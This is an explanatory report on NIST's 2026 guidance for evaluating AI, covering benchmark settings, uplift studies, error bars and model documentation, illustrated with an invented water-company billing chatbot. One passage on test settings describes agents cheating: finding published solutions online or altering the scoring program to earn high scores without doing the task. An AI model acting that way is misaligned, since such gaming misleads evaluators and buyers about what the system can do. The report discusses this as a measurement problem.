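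Under Practice 1.2, the evaluator looks for a suitable benchmark. The company probably won't find a public one about water bills. It could use a general customer-service benchmark, but would have to explain why skill at changing airline bookings predicts skill at explaining late fees. NIST also warns of contamination, since a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training.

The draft includes a table that separates purposes suited to automated benchmarks from those that need other methods. The company can use a benchmark to check whether the chatbot's answers are correct, but it has to test with customers to find out whether they understand the answers.

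### The settings of a test

Four principles guide the protocol in Practice 2.1: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. They often conflict. An evaluator comparing two models would normally give both the same prompt, but a prompt written for one may suit the other badly. Performance optimization means adjusting the prompts and other settings until a model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this "capability elicitation". Optimization takes time and money, and a buyer may learn little from the result about the product as customers will use it.

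The draft therefore emphasizes documenting the settings. It discusses how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts, and it also gives advice on agents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the draft covers scaffolding, agents' budgets and stopping conditions, and ExecutiveGov reports that it also addresses reasoning effort. The table explains the main settings for a language model or an agent.

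| Setting | What a full record gives | Why it affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text, including standing instructions and any worked examples | A reworded request can produce a different answer or a refusal |
| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings; the number of trials per question | Answers vary between trials, and the best of five beats the average of five |
| Reasoning effort | How much text the model may generate to work through a problem before answering | More effort often helps on hard problems, at a higher cost |
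| Scaffolding | The name and version of the software that runs the agent | Better software can help the same model remember earlier steps and recover from errors |
| Tools and internet | Each tool the model could use, and whether it could go online | A calculator removes arithmetic errors, and a search engine may find the answer key |
| Budget | The limit on tokens (units of text), time, cost or actions | A low limit ends some tasks before the agent can finish |
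| Stopping conditions | What ends an attempt, and how the evaluator scores unfinished work | An agent that stops early may have no chance to correct itself |

A made-up test shows how much the limit on an agent's actions can affect its score. The water company is considering an agent that corrects mistakes in bills, and tries it on 100 invented accounts with a limit of 20 actions per account. The agent corrects 58 accounts, finishes another 19 but gets them wrong, and runs out of actions on the remaining 23. The evaluator then raises the limit to 60 actions for those 23 accounts and lets the agent continue, and it corrects 16 of them. The score rises from 58% to 74% with the same model, prompt and accounts.

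Suppose a rival agent scores 65% with the 20-action limit. A buyer who saw only "74%" and "65%" would choose the first agent, which is weaker when both have that limit. Still, 74% is the relevant score if the company plans to allow 60 actions in real use, and the rival might also improve with a higher limit. An evaluator could report each agent's score at both limits, a small sensitivity analysis of the kind the draft also discusses.

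Internet access also makes cheating easier, which the draft covers too, according to ExecutiveGov. An agent that can search the web may find a published solution, and one with access to the scoring program may alter it. Either would earn a high score without doing the task. NIST's web page for the center also features a research post about cheating. Readers can learn from a record of the agent's tools that cheating was possible, but they usually need a transcript of its actions to see whether it happened.

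Practices 2.3 and 2.4 concern the test run. Tracking results helps an evaluator connect each score with the settings that produced it, and debugging catches faults in the test setup that look like model failures. For instance, if the evaluation software cuts off the end of a long bill, the agent may miss the amount due.

### What evaluators report

Practice 3.1 addresses the omission of error bars and other basic expressions of uncertainty, which NIST has observed in some presentations of benchmark results. NIST distinguishes two sources of variation in a score: the model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and the evaluator could have chosen other questions. Repeating each question reduces only the uncertainty from the first source. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published a few weeks after the draft, covers the calculations.

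NIST cautions that the analysis behind an error bar may not account for factors such as prompt format or the conditions in which an agent works. In the billing test, a confidence interval around 58% wouldn't show that a higher limit on actions raises the score to 74%.

Under Practice 3.2, evaluators share the details and data behind a result. NIST recommends that they consider publishing results for individual questions along with the totals. The water company might learn from these results that most of the agent's errors involve customers who moved house during a billing period, and could send those accounts to its staff. NIST calls releasing transcripts an emerging practice. Transcripts let outsiders check for cheating and grading errors, but can also reveal private test questions or personal data.

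Practice 3.3 covers evaluators' claims. An evaluator could make a qualified claim that the billing agent corrected 58 of 100 invented accounts with a limit of 20 actions. "The agent can correct customers' bills" would overstate the result, because the test included no real accounts.

The scores below apply to the practices as NIST, ExecutiveGov and the commenters describe them. An evaluator who followed every detailed recommendation in the draft might record more than they describe.

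| Checklist item | NIST AI 800-2, initial public draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, version, date | Implied: details of the evaluation |
| 2. Test items | Explicit: the choice of benchmark and the evaluation data |
| 3. Prompts, tools, settings | Explicit: the protocol settings |
| 4. Scoring rule and grader | Partial: scoring settings, but not clearly the grader's identity |
| 5. Runs and exclusions | Partial: trials per question, but not exclusions |
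| 6. Score and uncertainty | Explicit |
| 7. Tester and access | Not specified |
| 8. Limits | Explicit: qualified claims, and factors the analysis leaves out |
| **Result** | **4 explicit, 2 partial, 1 implied, 1 not specified** |

This is the most complete set of records in any NIST document so far, largely because NIST limited itself to one method. The weakness in item 7 matters because the draft is for developers, deployers and outside evaluators, who have very different access to a model.

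### Princeton's case for repeated runs

The Princeton researchers praised the draft's structure but objected that it focuses too much on capability (what a model can do) and too little on reliability (how dependably it does it). NIST says in the introduction that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The researchers wanted reliability treated as a separate objective, since the AI RMF makes "valid and reliable" the basis of trustworthy AI.

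For example, two hypothetical agents might each correct 70 of 100 accounts in a single run. Agent A always succeeds on the same 70 accounts and fails on the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on each account in every run. If the company runs each agent five times, A corrects the same 70 accounts every time, but B is expected to correct only about 17 accounts all five times (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The company can identify the accounts A fails on and give them to a clerk, but it can't do this with B because B could fail on any account.

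Princeton University's evidence comes from 14 models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers carried out more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions.
- Robustness is how well it copes with changes, such as a reworded request or a software fault.
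- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success.
- Safety covers how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

The same agent often got different results on the same task. Many agents handled real technical faults well but did poorly when the researchers only reworded an instruction, and most could not predict which tasks they would fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only slightly.

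The researchers also found that errors in a benchmark can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some of the official answers were wrong. An agent that confidently gave the right answer on those tasks lost a point for accuracy and looked overconfident. When the researchers used a corrected subset of the tasks, predictability scores rose for nearly every agent. The τ-bench transcripts also showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, which would not have been visible from total scores.

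The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used a small set of benchmarks. The newest models they tested are about a year old, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed. The argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on the size of that gap, because no single run can distinguish agent A from agent B.

NIST treats the number of times to repeat a test as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want several runs to be a basic requirement. The researchers have the better case for an agent that will change customers' bills without supervision. But if an evaluator only wants to rank models by their average score, spending the same money on new questions usually reduces uncertainty more than repeating old ones.

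### The civil-rights coalition and other comments

Eighteen civil-rights and consumer groups, including EPIC (2026), focused on the first part of the draft. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that even a well-run test can miss the most important harms if its objective does not include them.

The alliance had tried out the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, which means directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race. It wants Practice 1.1 to recommend testing for two kinds of discrimination in high-stakes uses. The first is disparate treatment, such as suggesting different neighborhoods to two buyers who differ only in race. The second is disparate impact, which can occur without any mention of race, for example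 if a model favors buyers from certain postal codes and so disadvantages one group. Under Practice 1.2, evaluators would document whether their chosen benchmark can detect such differences.

In its trial, staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also warns that a developer may withdraw a model used as a grader, which would break the evaluation. An evaluator could reduce the damage by recording the grader's exact version and keeping a set of human-graded answers to check its replacement.

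The coalition asked for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending, employment and health care, with results reported separately for each protected group. It also wanted monitoring after release and advice on what to do when a test reveals harm. These requests are politically difficult for NIST to meet, since the White House has told it to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. But NIST could add to Practice 1.1 a question about differences between groups, without prescribing a metric or a threshold.

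The Box Commons was more concerned with the readers of test reports. It expected insurers, regulators and organizations that issue credentials to rely on benchmark results, and asked NIST to consider readers without technical training. It also wanted guidance on evaluations done for certification.

The comment period closed on March 31, and NIST said it didn't plan to publish the responses, so the only public ones are those that commenters released themselves. NIST does not appear to have issued a revised or final version by early December 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the initial draft in July.

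### The draft on uplift studies

Benchmarks measure what a model does alone, so they can't show whether a billing clerk works faster with a chatbot, or whether a criminal accomplishes more with one than with a search engine. NIST has noted that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline. An uplift study provides that baseline by comparing people who have the AI system with people who don't.

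On November 24, 2026, NIST released the initial public draft of *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801) and invited comments until February 22, 2027. The draft is a Special Publication (SP), so it is not part of the AI 800 series, which contains the benchmark guide.

Some evaluators use "uplift" to mean any improvement in human performance, while others use it to mean the help an AI system gives to someone planning serious harm. NIST has worked with both meanings. The second draft of its misuse guidelines discusses uplift in chemical and biological tasks, and it lists studies of AI-driven productivity among the center's activities. The word is slightly misleading, because an AI system may make no difference or make people worse at a task.

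The standard method for measuring uplift is a randomized controlled trial, which medical researchers developed to test treatments. The AI system's effect on a person is the difference between that person's results with and without it, but nobody can observe both results under the same conditions. The evaluator therefore assigns people at random to a group that uses the system or a group that doesn't, which makes the groups similar on average. The difference between the groups' average results is an estimate of the average uplift.

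Suppose the water company recruits 110 clerks to resolve a difficult billing dispute. Of the 55 with the chatbot, 33 succeed (60%), compared with 22 of the 55 without it (40%). The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 2 to 38 points. The chatbot probably helps, but the company can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

That is a typical size for such a study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The 16 studies discussed had a median sample of 110 participants, with a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Six concerned biology, and seven examined misuse.

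### Why uplift is hard to measure

In a project led from the research institute RAND, Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems. Most are familiar from trials in other fields, although AI often makes them worse. The only one they consider specific to systems built on language models is that the system may change during the study.

Unlike a pill in a drug trial, an AI product may change during a study, because the developer may update the model, its safety filters or its tools without telling the evaluator. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a change affects all participants equally, the study can still give a valid estimate, but it measures the effect of a changing product rather than a single version. If some participants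 used the old version and others the new one, the average may not accurately describe the effect of either version.

The control group is another difficulty because its members always have some help, such as a search engine, older software or a human expert, and the uplift depends on which. Programmers, for example, had automatic code completion long before they had chatbots. As AI features spread through everyday software, working "without AI" also becomes harder to define.

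Members of the control group can also cheat by opening a chatbot on their phones. If a quarter of the company's control group did so and benefited as much as the treatment group, the control group's success rate would rise from 40% to 45%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 points to 15. Researchers suggested supplying restricted laptops, monitoring participants, or offering an amnesty at the end to encourage people to admit cheating. But excluding the cheaters can introduce a new bias, because they may have been the most resourceful people in the group. A report should therefore give the number of violations and the result with and without those participants.

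Participants' skill with AI also matters. A beginner may gain little from a chatbot today but a lot after six months of practice. Evaluators can measure this skill beforehand and balance it between the groups, or train everyone. Training makes the groups more alike, but it may make participants less representative of the people the study is about. Participants also know whether they have the chatbot, so their expectations can affect how hard they try. Evaluators can at least keep graders from knowing which group produced each piece of work.

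Evaluators studying misuse can't recruit terrorists, so they recruit students or professionals, who have different skills and motives. They also have to use proxy tasks, and they usually limit how participants can complete them. One interviewee stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

All these results become harder to use over time. An evaluator can rerun a benchmark on next month's model in an afternoon, but repeating an uplift study requires new participants. A developer deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how much it will help people who have had years to learn to use it, while a study conducted before release measures only how much it helps people at the time of the study.

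Most of the interviewees worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company, although such companies run some of the most consequential studies. The interviewees described problems they had noticed, but the interviews did not measure how much each problem changes a result.

### What a record of an uplift study needs

Readers often can't tell how serious these problems were in a given study. "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" asked one interviewee, who had been trying to interpret uplift results in developers' reports on their models. Nine of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews had been published, four were under review, and the researchers didn't expect to publish the other three because of security or commercial secrecy.

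The record checklist and the problems found by Paskov and colleagues together suggest what a full record would contain. The table is meant for judging guidance on uplift studies, including SP 2400-801, and does not summarize NIST's draft.

| Checklist item | In an uplift study |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, version, date | The exact model, filters and added tools; the first and last day; any changes in between |
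| 2. Test items | The tasks, and the reasons for thinking they resemble the real ones |
| 3. Prompts, tools, settings | What each group could use, how much time it had and what training it received |
| 4. Scoring rule and grader | The marking scheme, the graders' expertise, and whether they knew each participant's group |
| 5. Runs and exclusions | How many people joined each group, dropped out or broke the rules, and how the analysis treated them |
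| 6. Score and uncertainty | Both groups' results, the difference between them and its interval |
| 7. Tester and access | Who ran the study, who paid for it, and who could block publication |
| 8. Limits | The people, tasks and period to which the result applies |

The evaluator should write down some of this before the study begins, particularly the main outcome, sample size and exclusion rules. Otherwise it could try several ways of handling the cheaters and report the one with the most convenient result.

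Evaluators can't complete the first row without the developer's help. The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee that a model wouldn't change during a study, or to give researchers secure access to a saved copy. NIST can't compel a company to do either, but its center's voluntary agreements with AI developers may give it more cooperation than most evaluators get.

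## February 2026: how to report uncertainty in a benchmark score

NIST's benchmark guide recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. But an evaluator can calculate both a narrow and a wide interval from the same answers, and both can be correct because they describe different things. NIST examined the difference in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a final report by Andrew Keller and five colleagues, released in February 2026.

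### These questions, or all questions of this kind

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance across the much larger set of similar questions the benchmark could have contained. The share of correct answers is usually a good estimate of both, so the main difference is how uncertain that estimate is.

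*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with two models whose answers never change when a question is repeated. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But with another 100 questions of the same kind, each model's number of correct answers would typically vary by about 5, so a gap of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better in general.

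The purpose of the test determines which accuracy matters. If the water company has a fixed list of questions that its chatbot must answer correctly, it needs benchmark accuracy. If it wants to predict how the chatbot will do on customers' questions next year, it needs generalized accuracy. Wang thinks that most evaluators want to measure an underlying ability and should therefore account for which questions were chosen. NIST lets the evaluator decide but wants the test report to state the decision.

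### The two standard errors

Suppose an evaluator asks *n* questions and runs each one *k* times. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, assume that the model has a certain probability of answering each question correctly, and that each run is an independent draw with that probability. Let *B* be the variance of these probabilities between questions, and *W* the average variance between runs of one question. Then:

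- The standard error of benchmark accuracy is √(*W*/(*nk*)).
- The standard error of generalized accuracy is √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)).

Zhang and colleagues derive the formula for generalized accuracy. The formula for benchmark accuracy leaves out *B*/*n* because the set of questions is fixed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already split the variance of a score in the same way.

In an invented example, the water company asks its chatbot 198 questions, five times each, and the chatbot gets 80% right on average. *B* is 0.10 and *W* is 0.06. With right-or-wrong scoring, the two always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error of benchmark accuracy is √(0.06/990), or 0.78 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.5 points. The standard error of generalized accuracy is √(0.10/198 + 0.06/990), or 2.4 points, which gives a margin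 of about 4.7 points.

| Runs per question | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 0.5 points | 4.4 points |

The company can make the benchmark margin as small as it likes by adding runs, but it can't get the generalized margin below 4.4 points without adding questions.

The benefit of repeated runs depends on the benchmark. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations, the between-question share of the variance, *B*/(*B* + *W*), of 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a programming benchmark. At 0.59, even unlimited runs would narrow a single-run generalized interval by only about 23%, and at 0.95 by less than 3%. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, reports that differences between its 1,000 tasks made up 85–92% of the total variance,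 and concludes that three runs per task were enough.

To estimate *W*, the evaluator calculates the variance of the five results for each question and averages the variances over all the questions. The variance is 0.2 if the chatbot was right four times out of five, and zero if it was always right or always wrong. The 3.4 points in the table are correct, but the company could not have worked them out from a single run, because a variance can't be calculated from one result per question.

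Setting the temperature to 0 makes the answers nearly identical from run to run, but it may also change the score. When Zhang and colleagues had the small open model Llama 3.1 8B always choose the most likely next word, it scored 24.8% on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. With random sampling, which is common in ordinary use, it averaged 29.0% over 50 runs. For the four models they tested on MuSR, the best and worst single runs differed by 5.4 to 8.6 points.

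### How an unexplained margin misleads

If the water company reports "80%, plus or minus 1.5 points" without saying which accuracy it means, a manager may expect the chatbot to answer between 78.5% and 81.5% of new questions correctly. The proper interval for new questions is 75.3% to 84.7%, assuming customers keep asking the same kinds of questions.

A wide margin can also mislead. Suppose the company reports a margin of 4.7 points, then updates the chatbot and gets 77% on the same questions, again with five runs each. The update probably made the chatbot worse at those questions, because the margin for a difference between two such scores on the same fixed questions is only about 2.2 points. An engineer might dismiss the drop because it is smaller than the reported 4.7 points.

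NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A model with a clear lead on a leaderboard can therefore have no clear lead on similar questions outside the benchmark.

Comparing two models' separate intervals also loses information, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when judged from separate single-run intervals. An evaluator who compares the models question by question, and averages over many runs, can typically detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

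### Generalized linear mixed models

The calculations so far only average the results, and NIST calls such methods "regression-free". Its alternative is the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), an equation that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the AI model and the question. GLMMs are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark on medical decisions after mass-casualty events, is an earlier exception. A basic GLMM for right-or-wrong answers is:

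ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

Here *p* is the probability that a given AI model answers a given question correctly, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. The equation is "mixed" because the evaluator estimates a separate ability for each AI model, but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width.

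A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (*d* = 0) and a 38% chance on a hard one (*d* = 2). The evaluator averages these probabilities over the bell curve of question difficulty to get the model's generalized accuracy, which is about 71% if the curve has a standard deviation of 2.

A GLMM also estimates each question's difficulty and can divide the variance into shares, such as those between and within questions. Its intervals for generalized accuracy are often narrower. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, an independent summary of AI 800-3, reports that the NIST researchers favor GLMMs for small benchmarks, for tests of many AI models, and for studying difficulty or sources of variation. A company testing one chatbot can usually manage with the two formulas.

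### What the methods assume

Estimates of generalized accuracy depend on treating the questions as random draws from a larger population, but benchmark authors usually write questions, collect them from exams, or keep those that earlier models got wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that questions from the same subject or source may not be independent. If the company's 198 questions came from 66 sample bills, three per bill, and the three questions on each bill were always equally hard, the generalized margin would be 7.8 points instead of 4.7. NIST lists unjustified generalization among the open problems in AI measurement, and no formula can extend a result to kinds of questions that the benchmark doesn't represent.

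The basic GLMM also assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, which they may not if a benchmark mixes easy questions with a group that no model can answer. It further assumes that a hard question is harder for every model by the same amount on the log-odds scale, which is false if one model is good at chemistry and poor at physics while another is the reverse. Evaluators can add terms for such differences, and NIST notes that GLMMs provide some ways to check their assumptions. NIST's claim of better precision applies to GLMMs that are "well specified".

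The basic equation is closely related to item response theory (IRT), a set of methods that psychologists developed for exams. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested IRT software in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks. They found that classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could produce unreliable rankings and unreliable statistics about the questions when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI, where an evaluator may have twenty or thirty models instead of thousands of students.

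Ability is also different from accuracy. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, used an equation like the basic one and found a correlation of 0.99 between ability and average score on one dataset, with identical rankings. But more elaborate IRT models give some questions more weight than others. *Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with equal accuracy can then receive different ability scores, so a reader needs to know which equation the evaluator used.

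### The study of 22 language models

Keller and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data and on results from 22 advanced language models. They used three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The "simple average" method in the table estimates uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, as many evaluators do.

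| Accuracy estimated | Method | Intervals on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Simple average | Much too wide |
| Benchmark | Regression-free, with repeated runs | Valid and much narrower |
| Generalized | Simple average | Valid but the widest |
| Generalized | Regression-free, with repeated runs | Valid and narrower |
| Generalized | GLMM | Narrowest, but with more assumptions |

The methods gave similar estimates of accuracy, so an evaluator who switches to a GLMM can expect the margin of error to change more than the score. The simple average is also a reasonable choice for generalized accuracy when the evaluator can run the benchmark only once. It gives the wrong margin of error for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty about the choice of questions, which is already fixed.

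Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why the variance shares are useful. The models in one comparison averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the logic task, while performance varied more from question to question on the table task. An evaluator who can pay for extra runs would therefore gain more precision by using them on the logic task.

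The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond also showed patterns that an average score would hide. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be difficult for humans and AI models, or that the labels may be inaccurate.

Such estimates can also help evaluators find faulty questions. Using a simpler method, Zhang and colleagues picked out 18 questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where a model repeatedly gave much the same answer, which didn't match the official key. Eight of the 18 were mislabeled or ambiguous.

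### What the evaluator has to record

NIST wants evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The other records below follow from the calculations.

| Record | Why the analysis needs it |
|---|---|
| Every result, by AI model, question and run | To separate *B* from *W* and compare models question by question |
| The same identifier for a question in every run | To match results |
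| Runs per question, and any missing or excluded results | To use the right *k* and check for selective omissions |
| How the authors chose the questions, and which ones share a source | To judge whether the questions resemble independent random draws |
| Prompt, settings and grader for each run | To avoid mistaking a change of settings for chance |
| Benchmark or generalized accuracy | To choose the right standard error |
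| The equation, its assumptions and any checks | To let others repeat or dispute the analysis |

The results for 22 models, 198 questions and five runs would fit in a small file of 21,780 rows. Nobody can reconstruct those rows from a published average. An evaluator with a private benchmark could publish the rows with question numbers in place of the question text. These records would complete item 6 of the record checklist and most of item 5, but they might not show who ran the test.

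*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) did not have independent repeated runs for every combination of benchmark, question, model and scaffolding. It therefore could not separate the effects of particular combinations from chance differences between runs, and had to report them as one quantity.

### Criticism and related work

Error bars on a benchmark score may leave out the variation caused by prompt wording and test settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) suggests averaging over several wordings of a prompt, as evaluators do over questions. For settings such as the temperature or the scoring method, it recommends either averaging over alternatives or reporting how much the score changes between them.

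*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) credits NIST with improving the statistics of benchmark tests, but argues that even a rigorous accuracy figure is not enough to decide whether to deploy an agent. Accuracy measures how often a model is right, not whether anyone can catch its errors. A billing agent that flags doubtful cases may be safer than a slightly more accurate one that never does. The paper identifies a real limit on how much AI 800-3 can help a buyer, but not an error in its calculations.

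Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, cites AI 800-3 for the distinction between fixed and generalized accuracy. Costa advises forecasters to state exactly what quantity they are estimating before they fit a trend to benchmark scores.

CAISI, a center within NIST, used a related method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, without citing AI 800-3. It estimated model ability and task difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and its basic equation used the difference between the two, as AI 800-3's does. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, on a scale where each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds. CAISI described the margins as 95% confidence intervals but did not specify whether they allow for a different choice of tasks, an ambiguity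 AI 800-3 warns about.

The UK's AI Security Institute has applied item response theory to safety tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 192 language models on eight benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its score on the full benchmark, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. An evaluator who uses this method has to record which questions each model received, because two models with the same percentage of correct answers may have answered questions of very different difficulty.

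## July 2026: templates for public documentation of models and datasets

NIST wrote its 2026 guides on benchmarks, uplift studies and statistics for people who run tests. NIST AI 300-1 is for organizations that publish documents about an AI model or dataset. Test results are only one part of those documents. Developers already publish model cards and similar documents, but buyers have trouble comparing them because their templates differ. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes one structure for everyone to use.

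According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), this is the first document released in the zero-draft pilot. NIST plans to send it to the same standards committee as its unfinished draft on AI testing.

### Models, but not whole systems

The draft applies to any organization that provides or uses AI, and to any kind of model, from language models to simple predictive ones. The model or dataset itself doesn't have to be public. But the templates cover only models and datasets, and Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters.

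The water company's chatbot might consist of a language model, software that looks up the customer's account, and a filter that blocks answers containing other people's data. A document that follows the template would describe only the language model, so the company couldn't use it to find out how often the finished chatbot reveals an address.

The definition also makes test results harder to report, because outside testers can often access a model only with its filters on. A developer who lists the testers' results under "model" may attribute the filters' refusals to the model itself.

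NIST left systems out because it considers documentation practices for them less mature. It also says it found no principled way to include some components, such as filters, without including all of them, and it has asked reviewers to suggest one. The Center for Democracy & Technology had already urged NIST to give clearer guidance on documenting systems, according to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE. The center has a good case, because customers deal with systems, not bare models. Still, waiting for agreement on systems might delay a standard by years.

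### "Shall", "should" and "may"

NIST wrote the draft in the language of international standards, in which four common words have fixed meanings.

| Word | Meaning | Example from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Shall | A requirement, without which a document does not conform | Give enough information to tell which model the document describes |
| Should | A recommendation, which a conforming document can ignore | Communicate the objectives, findings and limitations of tests |
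| May | A permission | Include results from outside testers |
| Can | A statement of fact about what is possible | Long documents can overwhelm readers |

"Required" has the same limited meaning as "shall". Amironesei and Dunietz state that neither word reflects "any regulatory intent". A company's claim that its document conforms is valid only if the document meets every requirement.

A developer should fill in a recommended field under most circumstances, while NIST has no particular expectation about an optional one. An assessor checking for conformity must still accept a document that omits both kinds of field.

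### The model template

The base template for models has eight main fields, which NIST calls root fields. NIST kept it loose because it has to suit every context. An appendix contains a more detailed version, the default profile, which divides the root fields into subfields and raises the status of most of them.

| Root field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
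| 2. Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| 3. Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
| 4. Design | Optional | Recommended |
| 5. Training | Optional | Recommended |
| 6. Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| 7. Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| 8. Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

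Two further rules apply to every field. A developer who includes a field must fill it with matching information only. Information that matches a field must appear under that field, or the field must refer to it. These rules make documents easier to search and compare, but they apply only to what a developer chooses to publish.

Test results belong in field 6. The default profile divides it as follows.

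| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Methodology | How the evaluator measured, and whether software, people or both did the work | Recommended |
| 6.1.1 Evaluation datasets | A document for each dataset, with its role in the tests | Recommended |
| 6.2 Third-party evaluation | Who tested the model, what they covered and what access they had | Optional |
| 6.3 Quantitative and qualitative analyses | Overall results and results for separate groups or topics | Optional |
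| 6.4 Performance limitations | Weaknesses that tests revealed; when and how often tests took place | Recommended if the weaknesses are not obvious |
| 6.5 Metrics and results | Scores, especially on established benchmarks | Recommended |
| 6.5.1 Intended use evaluated | The task that a group of results concerns | Required if the document reports on several tasks separately |
| 6.5.2 Robustness | Performance under attack or in changed conditions | Optional |
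| 6.5.3 Reliability | How stable the results are, including confidence intervals | Optional |
| 6.6 Risk and impact analyses | Known risks, the evidence for them, and what risk remains | Recommended if the public record links this model or similar ones to harm |

The only requirement in this table is 6.5.1, and it doesn't apply to a developer who publishes no results. Because 6.4 is a recommendation, a developer whose own tests reveal a serious weakness can leave that weakness out of the documentation and still claim conformity.

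Field 6.5.3 is optional, which is hard to reconcile with the recommendation in NIST's benchmark guide to report uncertainty. The field also doesn't cover whether an interval describes benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, the central distinction in NIST AI 800-3.

The condition on 6.6 depends on harm that is already publicly documented. Most chatbots probably meet it because they resemble others with a record of harm, but a model with a new kind of dangerous ability might not. In its misuse guidelines, NIST instead asked developers to anticipate harm before building a model.

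### Stricter rules for datasets

The default profile for datasets is more demanding. Field 5.1.1, data validation, covers the methods and results of assessing whether a dataset is good enough for its purpose. NIST requires it if the dataset has at least one defined task.

Suppose one firm sells a set of 1,200 billing questions for testing chatbots, and another sells a chatbot model for answering such questions. Both products have a defined task. To conform to the default profiles, the first firm must publish evidence that its questions are sound, but the second doesn't need to publish evidence that its model works.

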